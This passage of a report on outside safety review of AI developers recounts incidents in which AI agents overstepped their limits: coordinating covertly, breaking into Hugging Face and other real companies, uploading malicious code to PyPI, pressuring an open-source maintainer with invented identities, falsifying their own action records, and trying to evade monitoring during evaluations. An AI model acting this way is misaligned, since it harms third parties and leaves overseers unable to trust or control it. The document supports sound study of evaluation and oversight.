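Anthropic did not release that version. It released a later one, after more training, and said it had largely fixed the underlying problem. The early model had followed almost any instruction in its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever sets up a model). Apollo's assessment may not have been what kept a dangerous model from being released, because Anthropic had already noticed similar failures in the same version, and developers routinely train a model further after an early test. The system card reported no second Apollo assessment of the finished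 model, so the evidence that the fix worked came from Anthropic.

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly available models, and published the results in August. Each company had remote access to the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. A competitor's employees are also outside reviewers, and probably the best equipped, because they have their own tests and know what to look for.

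Anthropic's researchers found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including planning attacks and developing biological weapons. They found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as their own models. OpenAI's researchers found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they made fewer false statements than OpenAI's reasoning models but were less useful.

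Neither company announced that it had withdrawn or delayed a model because of these results. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it had released in the meantime, was better at resisting misuse and flattered users less. But OpenAI had known about the flattery since at least April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it. The exercise was more useful for revealing differences between the companies' tests than for finding unknown dangers.

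### Four companies at once

METR's Frontier Risk Report examines whether AI agents working inside a company could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It might be as small as a few copies of an agent on spare company computers. If it were robust, it would keep running even after the company noticed it and tried to shut it down.

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also answered a questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR combined the answers with its own tests, published research and Rein's findings. It then assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity.

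METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. That may well be true, but METR relied on the companies for information about how they monitored their agents, and Rein had tested only part of Anthropic's monitoring. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so readers can't tell which had the worst problems. Each company got a private report, and outsiders can't easily find out what the companies did with these reports.

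### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. In each task, an agent must get hidden text, called the flag, by breaking into a piece of software through a particular flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

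OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. But the agents could all install software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other there. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and some had found a way onto the internet. Most of the 1,200 agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

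The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and thought the scoring program would check how they had got each flag, so they looked for a way to fool it, hoping to find clues in records of earlier tests stored on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords that people had accidentally exposed online, and on 11 July agents started running their own code on the company's servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About 700 agents took part.

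The agents gained nothing by it. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted the flags they already had.

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents used the software store so heavily that it broke down. The leaders handling the breakdown didn't know about the message board. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, a day after one of its security alerts went off.

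OpenAI had the expertise to notice the problem, and somebody there did about six weeks before the attack, but the warning never reached the people who needed it. Outside researchers might not have helped, because the staff who knew would first have had to tell them.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved. The security company CrowdStrike was already helping OpenAI check what the agents had done to both companies' networks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings on behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

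Their planned two days on site became six, and the extra days changed what they could conclude. They documented the changes unusually well.

The outside reviewers started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and part of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million entries on the board, but the full board arrived late on the last day. The reviewers told OpenAI in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

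On the second visit, the reviewers checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. The transcripts contained only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and put the share at roughly 30%. It then collected almost 1,200 transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

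On the third visit, the investigators repeated the check with a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and probably the right agent for another six. They estimated they now had a bit over 90% of the activity.

If the investigators had gone home for good after two days, they would have based their report on less than a third of what the agents did, in transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. They would probably have missed that some agents had falsified their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another, or had faked the result. An earlier automated search for deception had missed these cases. They were small experiments, but they are alarming because developers rely on such records to find out what an agent did. The investigators had also assumed that "PHASEONE"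 was a stage of a project, and only learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

The investigators had nearly complete data, so they could describe the agents' motives in some detail. The agents wanted to understand the scoring program more than they wanted to steal answers. They realised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in because it would help the group. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, more than 90% soon took part. The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

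There was a lot they couldn't check. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. These did not cover:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the break-in went
- whether similar incidents had happened before
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good
- what happened after 13 July, when agents went on to take over one of OpenAI's own research clusters

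The outside reviewers couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, with about $400,000 of free usage from OpenAI, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. They noticed it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They found no case of it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also ran out of time to read much of the analysis from some of their twelve automated searches.

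Since the incident, OpenAI has required monitoring of the models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) announced a more centralised way of responding to incidents.

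The outside investigators can't take credit for most of this. OpenAI ran its own investigation, and nobody had asked the outsiders to evaluate the fixes. They did make the public record more reliable, most obviously by showing that the transcripts they had been given covered a minority of the activity. OpenAI also used their work in its own report.

### Changes in decisions

In the table below, a "decision" means a choice about whether or when to train, use or release a model. Fixing a flaw doesn't count as a decision, although it may do more good.

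| Review | Who looked | What they found | What the developer changed | Did a decision change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early Claude Opus 4, spring 2025 | Apollo Research | Frequent deception; advised against any deployment | Trained the model further | Unclear; Anthropic released a later version |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, from May 2025 | UK institute, over several months | More than a dozen reported problems | Fixed software, rules and classifiers | None announced |
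| Each other's models, June–July 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Willingness to help with misuse; excessive refusals | Nothing clearly due to the tests | None announced |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | US institute | Two flaws that let attackers take over a session | Fixed both within one business day | None announced |
| gpt-oss testing method, summer 2025 | METR and others, several weeks | Weaknesses in the method; 17 recommendations from METR | Revised the method | Unclear; OpenAI delayed the release for more tests, then went ahead |
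| Anthropic's sabotage risk report, February–March 2026 | METR | Comments on two versions | Revised the text | None announced |
| Anthropic's agent monitoring, March 2026 | One METR employee, three weeks | Several new vulnerabilities | Patched some | None announced |
| Internal agents at four companies, February–March 2026 | METR, one month | Small rogue deployments were plausible | Not public | None announced |
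| Hugging Face incident, July–August 2026 | Three people, six days | How and why the agents cooperated; falsified records | Monitoring, isolation and training | Yes, OpenAI paused some training, but not because of the review |

The last column has no clear yes for OpenAI or Anthropic that resulted from outside review. This is less damning than it looks, because a company that fixes a flaw in a day has no reason to postpone a release, and most of these reviewers weren't asked whether the company should go ahead. Companies may also delay a model without announcing it or giving a reason. Still, there is very little published evidence that outside review will stop a dangerous project.

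### How much the published cases prove

Companies had a say in which of these cases became public. Brundage and colleagues point out that when an assessment uses non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, scope and whether it is published.

METR has been open about the terms of the Frontier Risk Report. The companies had no right to approve the public text, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project without explanation, and METR would not have mentioned its departure. All four companies named in the report stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether any others withdrew.

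The companies could also remove non-public details, and METR reported a removal only if it thought the detail was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. METR said its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgement calls, including how hard it argued over removals.

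The Hugging Face investigators faced similar pressures. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the investigators were free to describe the general terms of their work and say whether anything important was missing. OpenAI also insisted that they use no more than thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions, as METR does in the Frontier Risk Report. It would be unfair to trust them less than reviewers who say nothing about such pressures just because they were honest about theirs.

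Published reviews could understate or overstate how often outsiders find serious problems. Suppose outsiders carry out 20 reviews and find a serious problem in 10 of them. If companies allow publication of 8 of the reviews that found no serious problem but only 4 of those that did, the public sees a serious problem in 4 out of 12, or a third, when the true rate is a half. But people also tend not to write up a review that found nothing. If 3 of those reviews and 8 of the others are published, the public sees problems in 8 out of 11, or 73%. Nobody outside the companies knows how many reviews have gone unpublished, so a developer can learn from the published cases that outsiders sometimes find serious flaws, but not how often to expect it.

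There is also no comparison group. Rein found vulnerabilities in three weeks, but an Anthropic engineer with three free weeks and the same instructions might have found them too. A company could test this by having its own staff and a group of outsiders attack the same system separately, then comparing the vulnerabilities each group found.

Such a comparison would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both groups had missed. If the staff find 12 flaws and the outsiders find 8, with 4 on both lists, the staff have caught half of the flaws the outsiders found. They have therefore probably caught about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 24. Together the two groups have found 16, so about 8 are still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the easy ones. None of the reviews in the table included this kind of test, although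 it would take a large company only a few weeks of staff time.

Charnock and colleagues note another limit of the two embedded assessments they examined, the monitoring test at Anthropic and the Hugging Face investigation. Both were short, involved very few people and covered a narrow range of internal activity. If outsiders find several weaknesses under those conditions, there are probably more to find. But two or three talented people may have done something that a larger, less selective profession of reviewers couldn't repeat.

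Some of the findings would surely have come out anyway. Anthropic had already seen much of what Apollo saw, and OpenAI knew that its models flattered people. A customer or a criminal might eventually have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In these cases the outsiders mostly confirmed what the developer already knew or found problems sooner.

Learning about a problem sooner can still matter a lot. OpenAI would have learned about the message board eventually, with or without outside help, but it did so only after agents had broken into another company. An outsider who heard about the board in late May and asked who else knew might have prevented the attack, even without telling OpenAI anything new.

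## How outside involvement can fail or do harm

In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests that outside organisations had set up. Outsiders can also leak a developer's secrets, spread a dangerous method, or reassure people who should still be worried. Some people see little point in consulting a safety researcher about a system that already exists.

### Accidents during outside tests

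After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its hacking tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these tests Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All six involved test environments belonging to Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability for several developers.

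Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise against an invented company. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were online. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the invented company, found a real one whose website had the same name, and took passwords and several hundred rows of data. It realised the company was real but continued. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it realised the target was real.

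In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped program to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried several ways to pay for a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one. Early on, it had noted that uploading the program would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers.

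The companies describe the mistake differently. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew the connection was open. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that a Meta model also broke into another company's systems during an Irregular test, and that Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. OpenAI (2026) says one of its models attacked a real website after a similar mix-up over names in an Irregular test.

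Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* admits that internet access was on by mistake and that a background check did not reveal that the invented name matched a real domain. Irregular traces the problem to one scenario, while Anthropic describes three. The two accounts suggest that Irregular left its machines online, that Anthropic gave Claude false information about them, and that neither company checked.

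Outsiders can't easily establish more than that. Irregular wouldn't say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). An academic complained to The Record, a security news site, that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

The break-ins were easy to miss. They occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, so someone who read a thousand records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Irregular says the models usually went astray late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. Automatic monitors also struggle to distinguish an illegal attack from the attacks the model is supposed to make.

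Anthropic's large search missed a January test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems. Anthropic found the case in August, when it came across more tests with internet access while gathering records for METR to review. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations. The January break-in therefore resulted from one outsider's test environment and was discovered during preparation for another outsider's review.

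### The UK institute's open connection

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what they could do with a human attacker's resources. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

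In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

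AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when an agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They shut everything down within about an hour. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. AISI had also worded some tasks so that they seemed impossible to solve legitimately. OpenAI adds that AISI had told the agents which networks to attack, but not how they were allowed to use the internet.

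| Test | Who built the environment | How models got online | What nobody had properly checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking tests of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI models | Irregular | Someone left the connection open | Whether the machines were offline |
| Simulated networks, July 2026 | AISI | AISI allowed it | Whether newer models would use the connection against strangers |
| ExploitGym, July 2026 | OpenAI | Agents exploited an unknown flaw | How strong the isolation was |

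OpenAI had its worst accident in its own environment, so keeping outsiders away doesn't remove this danger. But handing a model to someone else adds a way to fail, because each side can assume the other has checked. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its own security, and it admits that this work missed evaluations, especially outside ones.

The people harmed usually have no say. The open-source maintainer hadn't agreed to be part of a government test, and the companies that Claude broke into hadn't hired anyone to test their security. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects that a mainstream security company could face lawsuits over similar mistakes.

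Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first suspected a problem. It soon restarted the internal ones, and by 31 August it had restarted the external ones too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outsiders who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- Keep the test offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
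- Have the model try to escape first, offline and with people watching closely.
- Make sure that the task can be solved, because agents with an impossible task often look for another way to finish it.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first sentence still applies if somebody leaves a connection open, but the second becomes false, and the model may then treat real companies as part of the exercise.

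These accidents are a reason to avoid careless hands-on testing, particularly of hacking. An outsider who only gives advice can't cause such an accident. A team that wants an outside test should find out beforehand who will check the network connection and when.

### Leaks and theft

Outside testers may have access or documents that a thief would want. METR, for example, had access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions. A tester typically reaches such a model with an API key, which works like a password for a program. Anyone who stole the key could ask the model for help with an attack that the public version would refuse to assist. Documents can be just as sensitive. David Rein's report on Anthropic's monitoring, for instance, would help a thief exploit any weaknesses the company hasn't fixed.

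Security companies can lose credentials while doing ordinary security work. One of the 15 computers that ran Claude's malicious program belonged to a security company that had no part in the test. The company routinely installs new Python software to scan it for malware. The program sent the company's credentials to a place where Claude could collect them, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. An outside AI tester that installs software in a similar way could lose a developer's keys too.

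Other agents may then find and use the keys. In the AISI runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did this with a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible.

Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or leaked their data, though it has an interest in saying so and had not finished its audit. Still, the known victims of its accidents were third parties rather than the developers who had hired it.

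An embedded assessment exposes more information, since people working in a developer's offices may come across secrets unrelated to their review. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them physically away from unrelated work, and limiting what they can take home. But they point out that a developer can protect sensitive material better in its own building than by sending it elsewhere. If reviewers read a document on a company computer and leave without a copy, no one can later steal the document from them, although they may remember what it said.

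For a remote test, the developer can issue a key that works only for one model and expires when the test ends, so a key stolen after that is useless. Contracts can reduce the risk further, but they won't stop someone from installing unsafe software by mistake.

### Keeping a dangerous method secret

An *information hazard* is true information whose spread could enable harm. Leaks of this kind are worse than stolen passwords, which a developer can change, because the developer can't make people forget a training method.

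Conjecture, an AI safety company, has published its internal policy for handling discoveries that would speed up AI development, such as a way to train networks faster. Other groups could use the same steps to handle a method that makes models better at hacking.

When a project starts, its leader meets the company's infohazard coordinator, a job that Conjecture gave to its chief executive, Connor Leahy. They discuss what the project covers, which files and posts already describe it, and who knows about it or needs to. Then they choose one of three levels:

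- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know.
- **Private:** certain groups may know, such as the staff of two organisations.
- **Public:** anyone may know.

Any staff member can ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. A technical idea that could conceivably lead to more capable AI should start out secret.

Each secret project has an access document, which lists the people who know about it and any details they may discuss more widely. A member who wants to bring in someone new first talks to the project leader and then informs the other members, who can object. The coordinator settles disagreements and can veto a person everyone else accepts. Members are supposed to share the information by talking where they can, because written copies are hard to track and even a deleted paragraph can survive in a document's editing history.

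It takes more people to relax secrecy under Conjecture's policy. Every project member and the coordinator must agree to move a project from secret to private. To make anything private public, the company needs the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Conjecture was still recruiting those outsiders when it published the policy. So even a policy designed to protect secrets requires outside consultation before publication, when a mistake would become permanent.

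Conjecture's policy is to dismiss anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior staff, but to treat honest mistakes leniently so that people will report them. The coordinator, who also knows every secret, normally decides whether a leak was deliberate, so the policy puts a lot of trust in one person. Conjecture says it designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks, not to resist spies.

Secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them. Conjecture calculates that if each person has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is only 21%. By the same arithmetic, the four university researchers with the surprising hacking result have an 81% chance (0.95^4) of keeping it secret, and telling one outside adviser lowers that to 77%. If the adviser tells ten colleagues, it falls to 46%. These numbers are rough because people don't leak independently. Still,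 the group should settle whom the adviser may tell before it explains anything.

Under Conjecture's rules, the group could let members discuss the jump in its model's score while keeping the method secret. But the group was planning to publish the method anyway, so showing it to one careful person first adds very little risk.

### False assurance

A favourable review can do harm if it makes people less careful. Evaluators themselves doubt how much their tests can predict. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that tests are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

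Reviewers are also short of time. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but got only four. According to a voluntary standard adopted by several evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

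Suppose that one model in ten has a serious flaw, and that tests never raise false alarms. If a thorough test catches the flaw 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2%. If a rushed test catches it only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%. A company could truthfully describe the model as "independently tested" in either case.

A developer can also choose who does the testing. Accenture, whose evaluators are to work inside Anthropic, has a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company addressed this possible conflict of interest in its press release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators.

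But reviewers do sometimes publish criticism of the company whose work they review. METR (2026) found several places where the reasoning in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was weak. Its main disagreement was about how likely Anthropic's tests were to detect misalignment if it was present. Someone who reads that review has more reason to doubt the tests than someone who reads only Anthropic's report.

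Test results can also support fairly specific reassurance. Mallen thinks there is now strong evidence that current AI systems that cheat on a task aren't doing it for some long-term goal beyond that task. Conrad Stosz of Transluce says that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about safety. A developer that gave up on outside tests because they are unreliable would have to rely on its own tests, which have most of the same weaknesses. It makes more sense to keep the outside tests and say exactly how long the reviewers had, which version they tested and what they didn't look at.

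### Adding safety to a finished system

Another objection is that consultation treats safety as separate from the rest of the design. An expert can't make an AI system safe by attaching a module to it. If the system's job is to choose actions, the whole system has to work to choose good ones, just as a whole search engine works to find the right page. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has similarly said that nobody treats keeping bridges up as a separate field from building them. On this view, people who build AI need to learn how to build it safely, and hiring a consultant doesn't replace that knowledge.

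Anthropic's research on cheating supports part of this argument. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that could reward cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was prone to break out of its isolated environment and attack other systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Without this training, the same model didn't behave as badly. An outsider who first saw the finished model could describe the behaviour, but the developer would probably have to retrain the model to remove the cause.

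Fixing such a problem during training can take much less work. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was learning to cheat. It went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training environments and continued. In April it paused other changes to its training environments for about a month to overhaul them, and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. An outside researcher could help with such a review, and the developer could still act on the advice.

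Developers can add some kinds of safety late, though. When outsiders found flaws in safeguards, developers could often patch them without retraining the model. Consulting outsiders also doesn't mean a developer regards safety as an optional extra, since bridge engineers have other engineers check their designs too.

Another objection is that much AI research is too far from a complete system for a safety review to make sense. Improving a learning algorithm is like improving mortar. The mortar affects whether a bridge will stand, but a safety expert can't say much about it until someone plans a bridge. At this stage, encouraging researchers to care about safety in general may be more useful than reviewing each project.

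This is reasonable while the idea is only on paper, but less so once somebody has trained a model with it. The university group's method more than tripled a small model's score on hacking tasks, and the group could measure that without building anything larger. A team will probably get the most from an outsider when it has something that works well enough to test and can still change how it trains the next version. The team whose agent copied the answer file has reached that point and should ask for advice before the next training run, while it can still fix the scoring program.

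## Why companies keep safety information to themselves

The team whose agent copied the answer file will probably need permission to ask an outsider for advice. The company's lawyers and managers can give several reasons to refuse, most of which would apply even if the agent turned out to be harmless.

### What a company can lose

An outsider who reviews a system learns how it works, and some of that knowledge could help a rival. Besides written secrets, Charnock and colleagues worry about tacit knowledge, such as how engineers approach security problems or improve an agent's performance. This is hard to control because a visitor can pick it up over lunch. But companies already run a similar risk when an engineer resigns, and the engineer may be able to join a competitor immediately, while a contract can make a reviewer wait before doing so.

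The university group with the surprising hacking result has a similar fear, that somebody else will publish first. A new training method may be short enough to explain in a paragraph, so the group could lose the credit through one careless conversation.

A written finding can also end up in court. Charnock and colleagues give the example of the US bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Suppose a reviewer reports in March that an AI company's monitor misses a fifth of planted violations, and in June an agent does damage through that gap. Anyone suing the company can use the report to show that it had known about the gap since March, rather than having to argue that it should have known.

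A written report could be used against the company in a lawsuit, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer a phone call or not to ask at all. But engineers need the details in writing to fix the problem, so avoiding a report makes the repair harder. A report may also help a company that acts on it, by showing that the company looked for problems and dealt with them. The company and the reviewer can agree that the reviewer will warn the company if anyone demands the reviewer's records, where the law allows, and will ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. That limits who reads the report but doesn't guarantee that it stays out of the case.

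Bad findings also hurt a company's reputation, especially if they contradict its public promises. While reviews are voluntary, this harm falls mostly on the companies that agree to them. Suppose two companies each have ten flaws in their monitoring. One invites reviewers, who find six and publish them, and it fixes all six. The other invites nobody. The reviewed company now has four flaws and the other still has ten, but a customer who searches the news will find six flaws reported at the first and none at the second. Charnock and colleagues expect this to deter some developers or make them allow less access. Customers could treat a refusal as a bad sign, but they rarely hear about refusals. METR, for instance, had agreed not to mention any company that dropped out of its Frontier Risk Report.

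Companies also worry about competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from colluding against their customers, for example by fixing prices. An agreement between AI companies to delay their next models could look like collusion too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) accepts that joint safety research has to comply with this law, but points out that companies can agree to keep up some level of investment in safety and still compete on everything else. The worry applies mainly to deals between competitors, and a developer that shows its agent to a non-profit isn't making one. If someone gives competition law as the reason not to share the agent, the team should ask for details.

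Finally, most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. An outside review that halved the risk would spare the public $5 billion of expected damage but save the company only $0.25 billion. If the review cost the company $1 billion, mostly through delay, a company that cared only about money would refuse it.

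Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, make the same point about companies' limited ability to pay, and add that future generations can't penalise anyone. They mostly assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe it, to see how bad the incentives could get.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Secrecy for these reasons protects the company and sometimes harms the public. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI and argues that some secrecy makes everyone safer.

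Each team in the model has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.9 that has cut its safety to 0.5, which scores 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 50%, instead of the 10% it would have been if the first team had won.

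A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. In a Nash equilibrium, each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for no benefit, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution.

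If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams cut safety the most, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2, up to the maximum of 1.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety depends on its lead. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by dropping just below 0.2. It would then have almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing. So the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3. The runner-up could then win only by giving up all precautions, which would gain it nothing, so the leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

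The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a paper from November 2026, describes a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting the industry into more companies shifts its resources towards speed. Knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. In the bottom row, however, where capability matters little and enmity is moderate, teams that can see each other take fewer risks than teams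 that know only about themselves.

The model is extremely simple. It has one race with one winner, and each team chooses its safety level once. Precautions always slow a team down, and every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. The safest column also assumes that teams don't know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be, but companies now test their own models constantly. That leaves the last two columns, and which is safer depends on numbers nobody can measure.

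In this model, the danger comes from companies knowing how capable their rivals are. The model has no outsiders, and nobody in it discovers flaws in safeguards. If a reviewer privately tests a company's monitor, the company's rivals learn nothing, so the model gives no reason to avoid the review. A review may also correct a mistake that the model leaves out, since a real company may think its safety level is 0.9 when it is 0.6. The model implies that companies should keep their capabilities private, but they often advertise their capability scores at every launch and keep quiet about the flaws in their safeguards.

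### Rivals that can react

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about openness between rivals. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily by itself, and a disaster, which would end both companies' profits, can happen only while the leading company is ahead of that research.

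If the risk is low, the two companies can't sustain a slower pace, because either one does better by racing. If it is high, both can limit development to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them. If it is moderate, each company will slow down only if it expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. A company can now pretend to hold back while racing in secret. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed and models stay hidden for six months, a company that cheats gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting, and at intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes restraint impossible. An embedded evaluator such as METR could help by revealing internal progress earlier.

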